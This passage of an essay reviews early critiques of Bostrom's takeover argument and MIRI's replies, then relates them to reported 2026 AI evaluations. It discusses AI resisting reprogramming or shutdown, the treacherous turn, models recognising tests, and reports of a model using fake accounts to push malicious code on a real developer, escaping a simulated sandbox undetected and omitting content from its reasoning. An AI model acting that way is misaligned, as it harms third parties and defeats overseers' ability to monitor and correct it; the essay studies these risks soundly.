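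Bensinger answered that the speed of computers alone would open a much wider gap than the one between elephants and mice. He also said that engineers can use methods that evolution could not easily have found, so the absence of those methods from nature tells us little. The second answer is better because the first again measures the gap in hardware, which is the kind of reasoning the elephant example was meant to discredit.

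The online reading group that had discussed Bostrom's takeoff chapter took up Davis's objection in *Superintelligence 8*. One participant suggested, much as Hanson did, that people owe their power to culture more than to general intelligence. Another said that people of 20,000 years ago had abilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a person with modern technology. A third replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. If accumulated culture accounts for most of human power, intelligence by itself gives less power than Bostrom supposed. But an AI that has read most of what people have written starts with much of that culture.

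On omnipotence, Davis could not see how an AI would "easily" defeat eight billion people who objected to being killed or enslaved. Bensinger answered that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees even though human power has obvious limits, and that an AI would need only enough power to beat its opponents. This reply addresses the word "omnipotence" but doesn't explain how an AI would defeat eight billion people. Humans also never depended on chimpanzees the way an AI would depend on the people who run its power stations.

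### A century of thought in an hour

Davis gave little weight to speed. He wrote that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything B can do for anyone willing to wait ten times as long. This is correct about what A can eventually achieve, but in a contest the slower side doesn't get the extra time. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* describes a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times faster, and predicts that the company will take over the world unless the potion leaks or a rival buys it. Hanson expected that kind of leak or sale.

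Bensinger made the same reply with a larger number. Bostrom had argued that a mind could physically run at least a million times faster than a human brain, partly because transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. Bensinger calculated that at a million times human speed, a group of AI scientists with no other advantage could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months.

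These figures assume that progress depends only on thinking time. In much of science, researchers also have to grow cells, build instruments and wait for patients to recover. Suppose a fraction f of research time goes into physical work that nobody can hurry, while the thinking gets s times faster. Then

overall gain = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. If a tenth of research time is physical experiment, thinking ten times faster makes research only 5.3 times faster, and even unlimited thinking speed gives at most a tenfold gain. At a millionfold speedup, the results depend almost entirely on f:

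| Share of research time that nobody can hurry | Overall gain | Time needed for a century of research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 times | 53 minutes |
| 0.1 percent | 999 times | 5 weeks |
| 1 percent | 100 times | 1 year |
| 10 percent | 10 times | 10 years |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 50 years |

With a tenth of the work physical, Bensinger's 115 years of progress would take eleven and a half years instead of an hour.

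Bostrom's description of a fast mind shows the same problem from that mind's point of view. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he imagined a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a teacup fall for several hours. (A one-metre drop would seem to last about 75 minutes.) To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a one-day experiment would seem to take 2,700 years.

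Bensinger granted the point in a footnote. If a breakthrough required a massive particle accelerator, he wrote, the resources needed to build it might limit the AI more than its thinking speed did, and people would find it easier to monitor and regulate. He added that nobody should gamble on such obstacles. The need for physical equipment, which Bostrom also addressed in an endnote, determines whether a century of research takes an hour or a decade.

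Nobody has measured f for science as a whole, and it can change. An AI could lower it by choosing more informative experiments or replacing some with simulations. If it ran ten experiments at a time where people would run them one after another, the ceiling in the example would rise from ten to a hundred. The AI would then need about ten times as much laboratory equipment, which costs money and is hard to hide. But f can also grow as a field matures. In *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on forms of superintelligence, a physicist described working on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but a few years later a publishable experiment was extremely hard to set up.

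Even with only a tenfold gain in research speed, a project that had six months to itself would complete five years' worth of research, equal to the widest gap in Bostrom's table of Cold War races. No country turned a lead of that size into control of the world. But some routes to power, such as hacking, need hardly any laboratory work. Persuasion is slower because people take time to answer. AI research is somewhere in between, since a large training run can take weeks however quickly the researcher thinks.

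### Understanding morality and following it

Bostrom had written that a definition of a moral term must eventually be expressed in machine operations and memory addresses. This sounded to Davis like the 1960s arguments that a machine that only manipulates registers could never be intelligent. Bostrom had also compared the difficulty of ethics to that of computer vision. Davis replied that Bostrom was already assuming somebody would solve computer vision.

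Davis thought that understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. Bostrom's scenario required an AI to understand it, because a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at manipulating people. Davis could not see what would be technically difficult about getting an AI that understood human morality to follow it.

Bensinger disputed this last step. He replied that a person can understand a stranger's motives without coming to share them, and that an AI could understand morality in the same way. He had given a similar answer to Richard Loosemore, one of the dissenters who were building general AI. Davis's own example of a master manipulator supports Bensinger on this point, since such a person understands other people's morality very well and isn't bound by it.

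But Davis could accept all of this and still say that understanding makes the job easier, because the makers can then simply tell the AI what they want. Bensinger thought the timing was a problem. If the programmers instil the values before the AI understands them, they have to define concepts such as "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves. If they wait until it does understand, they are relying on a powerful system they have no reason yet to trust. He also argued that it is easy to check whether a program is solving visual puzzles but harder to check its ethics, because people disagree about moral answers, and that an AI that gets ethics wrong doesn't necessarily become less powerful.

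Large language models have shown Davis and Bensinger each to be partly right. The models learned a great deal about human morality from ordinary text, as Davis expected, and nobody had to define "Gandhi" in code. They also learned it while still far too weak to take over anything, which makes Bensinger's timing problem less severe. But a model that can describe the right thing to do does not reliably do it. Companies train their models further to make them behave well, which would be unnecessary if understanding were enough.

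### The admirable dead and the off switch

Davis proposed a way to get an AI to follow human morality. Its makers would name a group of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the AI had read, and then instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead so that the AI cannot manipulate their opinions. Davis offered this only as a minimum standard, to rule out exterminating or enslaving humanity. He disliked Bostrom's idea that a superintelligence should look for a better morality than ours, and said he would feel safer with one guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700, than with one that considered for itself what is moral.

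Bensinger found the use of dead people interesting, and noted that Bostrom also wanted to tie an AI's values to something at a particular time. He thought the rule might have loopholes and be too complicated to implement directly. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* gives cases where it is hard to know what the dead would have thought, such as crude brain emulations, or tiny robots that give morphine to suffering wild animals. It adds that the AI might build a second AI with slightly weaker safeguards, which the dead might have considered foolish but not immoral.

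The example of the morphine robots does little to weaken Davis's rule, because he meant the rule to prevent extermination and slavery, and it is easy to guess what the dead would have thought of those. The second AI is a more serious problem, because a series of steps that each seem acceptable could end in a machine that no longer follows the rule.

Davis also wanted any computer or robot that might try to preserve itself to have an off switch that it could not block. Its builders could hide a device inside it that cuts the power or, for "something more dramatic", sets off a small grenade. Under his proposal, ordinary, well-understood programs would run the power grid and nuclear weapons. The obvious reply, which *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* makes at some length, is the treacherous turn. The AI could hide its intentions until it could stop anyone from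 reaching the switch, until the world could not do without it, or until it had built another AI with the same goals and no switch. A grenade is also better suited to a robot than to software that can run on many machines. The switch would work against an AI that showed its intentions early, but Davis gave no reason to expect an AI to do that.

He did not rely on these measures completely. Something could always go wrong, he wrote, and a foolish or malicious person might build a superintelligence that had no moral sense and controlled its own off switch. He did not object to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, in the spirit of the Asilomar guidelines on recombinant DNA, though he did not expect them to affect research for the foreseeable future. But he rejected the idea that nearly omnipotent machines are bound to come and that people can only try to give them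 the right morals.

### Neil Lawrence on information and energy

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Sheffield, complained in a 2016 review of Bostrom's book that it never defined intelligence. Bostrom did say what he meant by the word, but he offered no way to measure it. Lawrence thought the lack of a measure let Bostrom combine different aspects of intelligence in whatever way produced the worst scenario.

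Lawrence defined intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a given task. He added the reference to a given task after Bensinger and another reader called the first version sloppy. Under the revised definition, a system's intelligence depends on the task, which is close to Davis's objection to measuring intelligence with a single number.

Lawrence compared an intelligence explosion to the history of machine tools. People built tools that made more precise tools, and precision soon far exceeded what a human hand could manage, but it never became infinite. He expected intelligence to level off too, because small errors in a forecast grow as it reaches further ahead. If each extra day of forecast doubles the computing required, a mind that computes a million times faster can forecast only about twenty days further. This limits Bensinger's speed argument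 even where no laboratory is involved. But a planner only needs to see further ahead than its opponents to win, and Lawrence agreed with Bostrom that intelligence would probably level off far above the human level.

He also thought that Bostrom had ignored how little people can communicate compared with how much they compute. On his rough figures, a brain performs about 10 trillion calculations for every bit it can pass on, while an ordinary computer performs about ten. Lawrence (2017) later argued in *Living Together* that this is the fundamental difference between human and machine intelligence. In the review, he suggested that emotional intelligence might be a product of this human limit on communication, so that no machine without it could outperform people at everything. He may be right, but an AI could take over without outperforming people at everything. Computers that can share nearly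 all they work out would also coordinate much more easily than their human opponents.

Lawrence's last objection was about goals. Bostrom had imagined an AI that makes a million paperclips and then uses up the world's resources checking its count. Lawrence replied that an intelligent system that is uncertain, and has little to gain by acting, does nothing and saves its energy. This follows easily from his definition, in which wasting energy is unintelligent. An AI that cared only about the count would have no reason to save energy for anything else. Lawrence would call it stupid, but it could still be dangerous.

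### The Riemann hypothesis

Davis's main example of a dangerous task was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He took the example from Bostrom, but according to LessWrong, the story of an AI that turns the solar system into computing matter to find the proof may go back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

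Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as calling the proof the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky expected the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at building AI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, emphasized that an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months, and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work to the right setting, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

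The proof bears on Davis's first objection. Williams (2026) noted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it came exactly six months after OpenAI announced the first solution of a fairly famous problem by a language model. AI therefore went from notable to historic results in mathematics very quickly, which fits Bostrom's view that the distance from ordinary ability to Einstein's is short. But Williams also raised the possibility that such models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which would support Davis's view that intelligence is not one number.

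It is much weaker evidence about power. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check it, so mathematics belongs in the top row of the table, where nothing physical holds research back. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, a neuroscientist's reaction to the news, Neuroskeptic (2026) contrasts mathematical proof with the "empirical world of evidence, experiments, and data". How much AI can speed up empirical research depends on what share of the work cannot be hurried.

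The proof also doesn't settle whether the task was dangerous. Davis had said that nobody should write a program that believes it has a blank cheque to spend the world's resources, and nobody did so in this case. Bostrom's warning was about a superintelligence with a single final goal and the means to pursue it without limit. Claude was working with a mathematician on a problem he had chosen, and neither of them needed vast resources.

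## Searle, Brooks and Danaher on machine motives and hidden intentions

Davis assumed that a superintelligent machine could have harmful goals, and asked how much it could do to achieve them. Several other critics in the autumn of 2014 denied that a machine would have goals of its own. In 2015, John Danaher raised the problem that if a machine can have harmful goals and hide them, its makers may learn nothing from its good behavior.

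### Machines without desires

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, had argued for decades that running a program is not enough to give a machine a mind. Searle (2014) applied this argument to Bostrom's book in *What Your Computer Can’t Know*, published in the *New York Review of Books* on 9 October. He distinguished things that exist regardless of what anyone thinks, such as consciousness, from things that exist only because people interpret them in a certain way, such as computation. In his example, given in COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a computer adds 2 and 2 and outputs 4, but the output means nothing until a person reads it as a number. Searle similarly argued that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess because, unlike Kasparov, it was not conscious of anything.

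Searle concluded that a machine could not be malicious, because real malice requires consciousness and the machinery "has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". He allowed that a conscious person could program robots to kill every human in sight. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine compared the remaining danger to that of fires and nuclear reactions, which people can also misuse.

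Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, told worried readers to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014). He thought they had confused real progress in one part of AI with "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". People had been flying for more than a century, he pointed out, but researchers at MIT had only recently got an aircraft to land on a branch, as birds do. That took a mathematical understanding of stalling, and more computing power alone would not have been enough. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard", and that robots using it would be useful tools.

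Brooks's evidence on timing did not support his confidence that human-level AI was far off. He cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of when it would arrive, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that everybody was guessing. Sotala replied in a comment that nobody should be sure such AI is far off if nobody knows when it will arrive.

The same month, the online magazine Edge invited scientists to comment on a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called the fear of AI a new version of old religious ideas, with an end of days and an all-powerful being. He said this fear distracted people from devices that can do physical harm. He argued that if somebody works out how to print cheap assassination drones, it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm sends them out.

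The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known contribution, complaining that stories of an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that despots and psychopaths want to dominate others because of how natural selection shaped the brains of one species of primate, and that intelligence itself requires no such wish: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He also found it telling that so few prophets imagined an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems without a desire to conquer.

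### Harm without malice

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, replied to the Edge contributors on 18 November in MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014). He welcomed Pinker's remark as agreement with the orthogonality thesis but denied that it made AI safe, because instrumental convergence can give a machine reason to seize power even if it has no lust for power.

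Another contributor, Kevin Kelly, had doubted that an AI would gain anything by making its own program unalterable. Muehlhauser answered that an AI is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to resist reprogramming. He replied to Lanier that people's "actuators", meaning their hands and other means of acting on the world, are not the reason they rule the planet. Lanier's drones would need to be controlled no matter who sent them, but a clever attacker would also look for weapons that nobody had thought to control.

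Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, then added a reply on Edge. He wrote that the main worry was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", not consciousness. By quality he meant how well an action is expected to serve an objective that people have specified. He warned that people may specify the objective badly, and that instrumental convergence would apply to any sufficiently capable system.

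Russell described the problem of a badly specified objective mathematically. When a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. The more powerful the system, the more harm this can do. Suppose a region has 100 hectares of land, half under factories and half under farms, and its people's welfare is √(xy), where x is the area of factories and y the area of farms. Someone tells a planning system to maximize factory output and forgets to mention food. If the system can convert only ten hectares of farmland, welfare falls from 50 to about 49. If it can convert all of it, welfare falls to zero.

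The disaster in this example occurs only if factories and farms compete for the same land and the system has no reason to stop building. An instruction to build exactly sixty hectares of factories would have done the region almost no harm. Bostrom answered the proposal to limit an AI's goals with the example of an AI that never stops checking its paperclip count, but this requires a machine whose only goal is certainty.

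In January 2015 Rob Bensinger responded to Brooks and Searle in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*. He later added that Bostrom had expressly made no assumption about whether a superintelligent machine would be conscious or have "true intentionality", and that Searle did not mention this. Bensinger asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight that Deep Blue was steering. They would want to know how well Deep Blue chose moves, not whether it was really a chess player. Its consciousness would matter for a different reason, because people might have obligations to it if it were conscious.

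Searle granted that robots without desires could kill people if somebody programmed them to, so his only remaining defence was that somebody would have to intend the harm. Bensinger's example of Knight Capital, a trading firm, shows that harm does not require intent. In 2012 the firm's faulty software made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. The case is not a model for a takeover, however, because the software did nothing to stop its owners from switching it off.

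The replies answer only Brooks's point about motives. A machine without a will can be dangerous, but no argument about motives can refute his forecast that powerful AI was centuries away. Russell answered the forecast with an example from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One expert's mistake doesn't make the next dismissal wrong, and Russell himself said he was not offering a proof. Bensinger gave the more useful answer that a long wait is no comfort if AGI is 200 years away but safe AGI would take 250.

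Brooks also said later, in remarks quoted by The Robot Report, that all AI systems were "very narrow tools", which is no longer true of the leading models.

### Smart machines that want nothing

Pinker's position is harder to refute than Muehlhauser suggested. The replies do refute the idea that an AI would need a primate's urge to dominate in order to seize power. But intelligence is not the same as wanting something, so an intelligent machine could have no goal beyond its current task. It might answer a question and stop. Instrumental convergence gives such a machine no reason to seize anything, because the argument is only about what would help a machine achieve a goal it already has.

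Deep Blue is an awkward example for MIRI. It selected effective actions better than the world champion did, yet it took no steps to get more hardware or to keep Kasparov at the board. Its search covered only chess moves. Bensinger knew this, and wrote that the AI Bostrom imagined would have Deep Blue's skill over "arbitrary physical configurations". So a system that selects effective actions for a badly specified goal poses this danger only if the actions it considers extend to the wider world and it goes on pursuing the goal beyond a limited task. The exchanges of 2014 hardly addressed whether useful AI has to be like that. Bostrom suspected that powerful tools would end up behaving like agents anyway, and in 2019 Eric Drexler based an alternative account of AI on the opposite view.

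Since then, companies have chosen to build software that acts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that AI increasingly works as an agent on long, multi-step tasks.

One of the institute's own tests produced an example of harm without malice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had left internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer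 into approving malicious code.

People could call the incident a problem without deciding whether Mythos 5 really wanted the data. In Russell's terms, the real developer was a variable that the objective left out. But the task was small and had a definite end, so the incident is much better evidence for careless harm than for the open-ended ambition in Bostrom's scenario.

### The comparison with sceptical theism

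Danaher, a lecturer in law at the National University of Ireland, Galway, was willing to grant most of Bostrom's argument. He wrote that he wanted to "debug" it, and objected to one step, the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to win. Bostrom had used it to answer critics who proposed keeping a new AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many realistic tests.

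In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, published in *Minds and Machines* in August 2015, Danaher compared this answer with a reply from the philosophy of religion. Opponents of theism argue that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only where some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe described a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none. Sceptical theists reject this inference because, they say, people know too little about possible goods, and about how goods depend on evils, to tell pointless suffering from suffering that only looks pointless.

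| | Sceptical theism | Treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| Belief under challenge | God exists | A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity |
| Evidence against it | Some suffering seems pointless | The AI behaves well in every test |
| Inference the critic draws | The suffering probably is pointless | The AI probably is safe |
| Reply that blocks it | God may have reasons that people cannot grasp | The AI may be playing a longer game than people can follow |

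Danaher was interested in how the doubt behind this reply spreads to many beliefs beyond the one it was supposed to protect. Suppose a sceptical theist walks through a wood and finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost anyone would untie the child. But the theist has said that, for all people know, terrible suffering is necessary for some greater good, and so seems to have no grounds for thinking that a rescue would do more good than harm. Other critics argue that sceptical theists can no longer tell whether God is lying to them.

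Belief in the treacherous turn casts doubt only on what we know about AI, but that doubt is extensive. If an AI might fail tests on purpose, as Bostrom had suggested, a machine that seems too weak to be dangerous may be hiding its abilities. Danaher asked how anyone could then be sure that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was not already superintelligent and waiting to be released. Years of benefits from an AI would not prove it safe either, because its long-term plans could still be fatal.

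Danaher drew two opposite arguments from this doubt. The first is a reductio, which rejects an idea because it leads to absurd conclusions. Engineers successfully judge machines by their past behaviour all the time, and Danaher compared refusing to do so with David Hume's point that nobody can prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which is correct in a sense but which everyone rightly ignores in practice. The second argument accepts the doubt. If people really cannot tell a safe AI from a dangerous one that is waiting to act, they should stop all AI research at once and hope that no existing machine is already dangerous. Danaher did not choose between the two arguments. He asked participants in the debate to say what standard they were using, and in particular when something merely possible becomes likely enough to act on.

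### When good behaviour counts as evidence

The comparison with Hume is the weakest part of the paper. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction and gives no reason to expect a change tomorrow, whereas the treacherous turn gives a specific one, because an AI that gains by behaving well today may not gain by it after its release. Employers allow for the same possibility when they treat an employee's punctuality during probation as weaker evidence than the same punctuality five years later, and they can do this without doubting induction in general.

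This also limits which machines the doubt applies to. A machine can fake good behaviour only if it can represent the people testing it, work out what they want to see, and tell when it is being tested. Nobody had reason to think Watson had these abilities. It might have been hiding them, but that possibility deserves very little weight without some independent sign that it could.

Unlike theologians studying God, an AI's makers can also run the same test a thousand times, inspect the machine's internal workings and deliberately train a harmful version to see whether their tests catch it. Danaher thought the comparison favoured the sceptic, because the whole world is evidence about a God who supposedly made everything, while an AI in a box provides much less evidence about itself. He was right about tests in a box, but other evidence is available.

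How much a clean record is worth depends on how often the AI recognizes a test. Suppose its developers start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that it is hostile. A safe AI passes every test. A hostile one passes every test it recognizes and misbehaves in a tenth of those it doesn't. If each test is independent of the others, then after 100 clean results the developers should believe the following:

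| Share of tests a hostile AI would recognize | Chance that the AI is hostile after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0003 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 96 percent | 6.9 percent |
| All | 10 percent |

Danaher's problem arises in full only in the bottom row, where tests cannot change anybody's mind. In the row above, tests still provide some evidence, but the developers would need about 2,600 of them to learn as much as they would from 100 if the AI recognized none. The developers did not get their original 10 percent estimate from the tests. If testing cannot change it, those who fear AI must defend their estimate with other arguments, and those who don't can no longer cite the AI's good record.

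### Models that recognize tests

By 2026 this had become a practical problem. AISI found that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend. Early that year METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had warned that Anthropic's alignment tests might be less sensitive for this reason, and pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

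The 96 percent figure needs qualifying before it goes in the table, because considering that something may be a test is weaker than recognizing one, and a perfectly safe model can do it too. To assess deception, we need to know how often the model also suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so just as often, it cannot tell the two apart, and a hostile model would have to behave well everywhere until it no longer feared being caught. If it rarely does, the tests are poor evidence of how it behaves outside them. The written reasoning may also omit some suspicions, so the true figure could be higher than 96 percent.

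The 2026 evidence weakens one reply to Danaher, that a machine able to recognise a test is far-fetched. It doesn't show that any model has taken a treacherous turn. Mythos 5 misbehaved openly during an evaluation, which a good deceiver would not have done. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was due to better training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Observers can't tell which explanation is right from the behaviour alone, which is almost the same problem Danaher raised.

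Reading a model's written reasoning is one way around the problem, but it is getting less reliable. According to Ifeng Tech, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can solve more without writing anything down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning, though only when the researchers told them to, and they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

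AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

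Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its case on the models' good behaviour, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and monitoring of the models in use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked from the company's internal report and ran no tests of their own. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

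This partly answers Danaher, because people who cannot trust an AI's good behaviour can still infer safety from what it is unable to do, provided it is not hiding its abilities. Danaher imagined a Watson that plays dumb to show how absurd the doubt could become. Anthropic's report now argues at length that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and lists the chance that they do among its limitations.

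## Loosemore and Goertzel, dissenters who were building general AI

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel did not share Rodney Brooks's view that powerful AI was centuries away, which had let him set the takeover argument aside. Both were trying to build AGI, and in 2012 they had published a chapter together called "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable". Goertzel, who worked on the open-source AGI project OpenCog, wrote in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) that he expected human-level AI within ten or twenty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted a complete transformation of the world sixteen years after human-level AI, but Goertzel thought it would come much sooner. Both Loosemore and Goertzel accepted that AI might improve quickly, but they denied that disaster was the likely result.

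### The nanny with a dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) attacked three well-known scenarios and gave each a mocking name. The Gobbling Psychopath is AI researcher Steve Omohundro's machine, which resists being switched off and grabs resources whatever its goal. The Smiley Tiling Berserker is Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which learns to recognize smiling faces and ends up covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. The Maverick Nanny comes from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, in which a computer told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip.

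Loosemore considered the nanny a contradiction because it is too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that kindness might mean doing something to people violently against their will. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this. Bill Hibbard had objected to the smiley faces in the same way in 2006, arguing that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

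Loosemore thought a second piece of code could prevent such mistakes by comparing the AI's plans with what the programmers said they meant. Yudkowsky had suggested this kind of check, but warned that it could fail too, because the easiest way for an AI to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might be to rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without asking.

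The two sides were describing different programs. An AI that must ask before every action has to ask before rewiring anyone, but for an AI that tries to maximize approval, rewiring people is a very effective method. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, Loosemore accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency outranks every other consideration, when a designer could easily rank it low. He was right that a program that must always ask first avoids this particular failure.

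But the check also has to catch harmful plans nobody foresaw. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand, its errors are independent, and the AI will carry out any harmful plan that passes. If the AI comes up with ten harmful plans, there is a 1 percent chance that at least one gets through. With a thousand plans the chance is 63 percent, and with ten thousand it is almost certain, so the same check gives less protection as the AI gets better at searching for plans.

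### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore thought these scenarios came from one way of designing AI, which he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine combines symbols with clear meanings into statements about the world, each with a degree of truth. Its goals are statements too. It uses a formula to score every possible state of the world and chooses the actions with the highest expected score.

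He argued that people who imagine this machine going wrong also give it, without saying so, a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Once it has reached a conclusion, it cannot consider the possibility that its own reasoning went astray. His case against the doctrine runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have blurred edges, its probabilities can be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short because computing power is limited.
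2. When it settles on the dopamine drip, its programmers tell it that the plan results from a mistake in its design.
3. To go ahead anyway, it must treat its conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions can be wrong.
4. No coherent intelligence could tolerate that contradiction.
5. The machine would therefore notice the flaw early on and redesign itself to be safer.

In the longer version, Loosemore called the clash in the third step "the heart of the argument." He also argued that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored evidence on many other occasions, and asked how such a machine could ever have become superintelligent.

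Loosemore cited a thought experiment by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of MIRI as evidence that people actually assumed the doctrine. Their "Golem Genie" has enormous power but recognizes only precise rules and values, so it acts in ways that violate common sense. Loosemore read this literalness as a plain statement of the doctrine.

### Knowing what people meant

Yudkowsky had already argued against this kind of objection. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, he wrote that even good programmers tend to imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine", an agent that receives its code as a set of instructions and can reinterpret them if the programmer has made a mistake. But an AI has no separate self that reads the code and decides whether to follow it, so any wish to correct the code has to come from the code itself.

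Rob Bensinger answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument much as he later answered Davis. He argued that an AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, and that its makers' intentions would be just one more fact it knew about the world.

This reply defeats the third step of Loosemore's argument. The nanny can accept that it is fallible and believe everything its programmers tell it, including that they gave it the wrong goal. It can also correct every mistaken belief it has about brains and dopamine. Its goal is still to maximize pleasure, and the programmers' regret is no evidence that the drip produces less of it. Similarly, people who use contraception know why evolution gave them a sex drive but don't feel obliged to serve that purpose.

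Loosemore's point about upbringing fails because mistakes about values are harder to catch than mistakes about the world, an objection Bensinger also raised against Davis. If a machine ignored evidence about steel, its bridges would collapse and somebody would fix the machine, but one with a slightly wrong goal could design excellent bridges for years without anyone noticing the mistake.

Loosemore's conclusion does follow if the machine's goal is to do what its makers meant. The programmers' complaint is then direct evidence that the machine has misunderstood its goal, and a very intelligent machine would take it seriously. The two sides were assuming different designs. Yudkowsky and Bensinger assumed that the goal is separate from everything the machine learns, and that no discovery can change it. Loosemore assumed that the machine interprets its goal using all its other knowledge, and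 that the goal refers to its makers' intentions. He could fairly say that nobody has to build the kind of machine Yudkowsky and Bensinger assumed. But he also claimed that even the worst logic-based design would make itself safe, which intelligence alone does not guarantee.

### Many weak constraints

Loosemore proposed an alternative called "swarm relaxation". Such a system consists of many small elements, which may have no clear meaning individually. Weak constraints link the elements, and each element keeps adjusting itself to satisfy as many of them as it can. The constraints are weak in that the system can violate any one of them if enough others conflict with it. The system's values would work the same way, so no single badly worded goal could ruin everything.

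An example shows the appeal of scoring plans against many small constraints. Suppose the dopamine plan gets 100 points for pleasure but violates 500 constraints about consent, dignity and what people say they want. If each violation subtracts one point, the plan scores −400. A plan to give everyone more holidays gets 60 points for pleasure but violates 20 constraints, so it scores higher, at 40.

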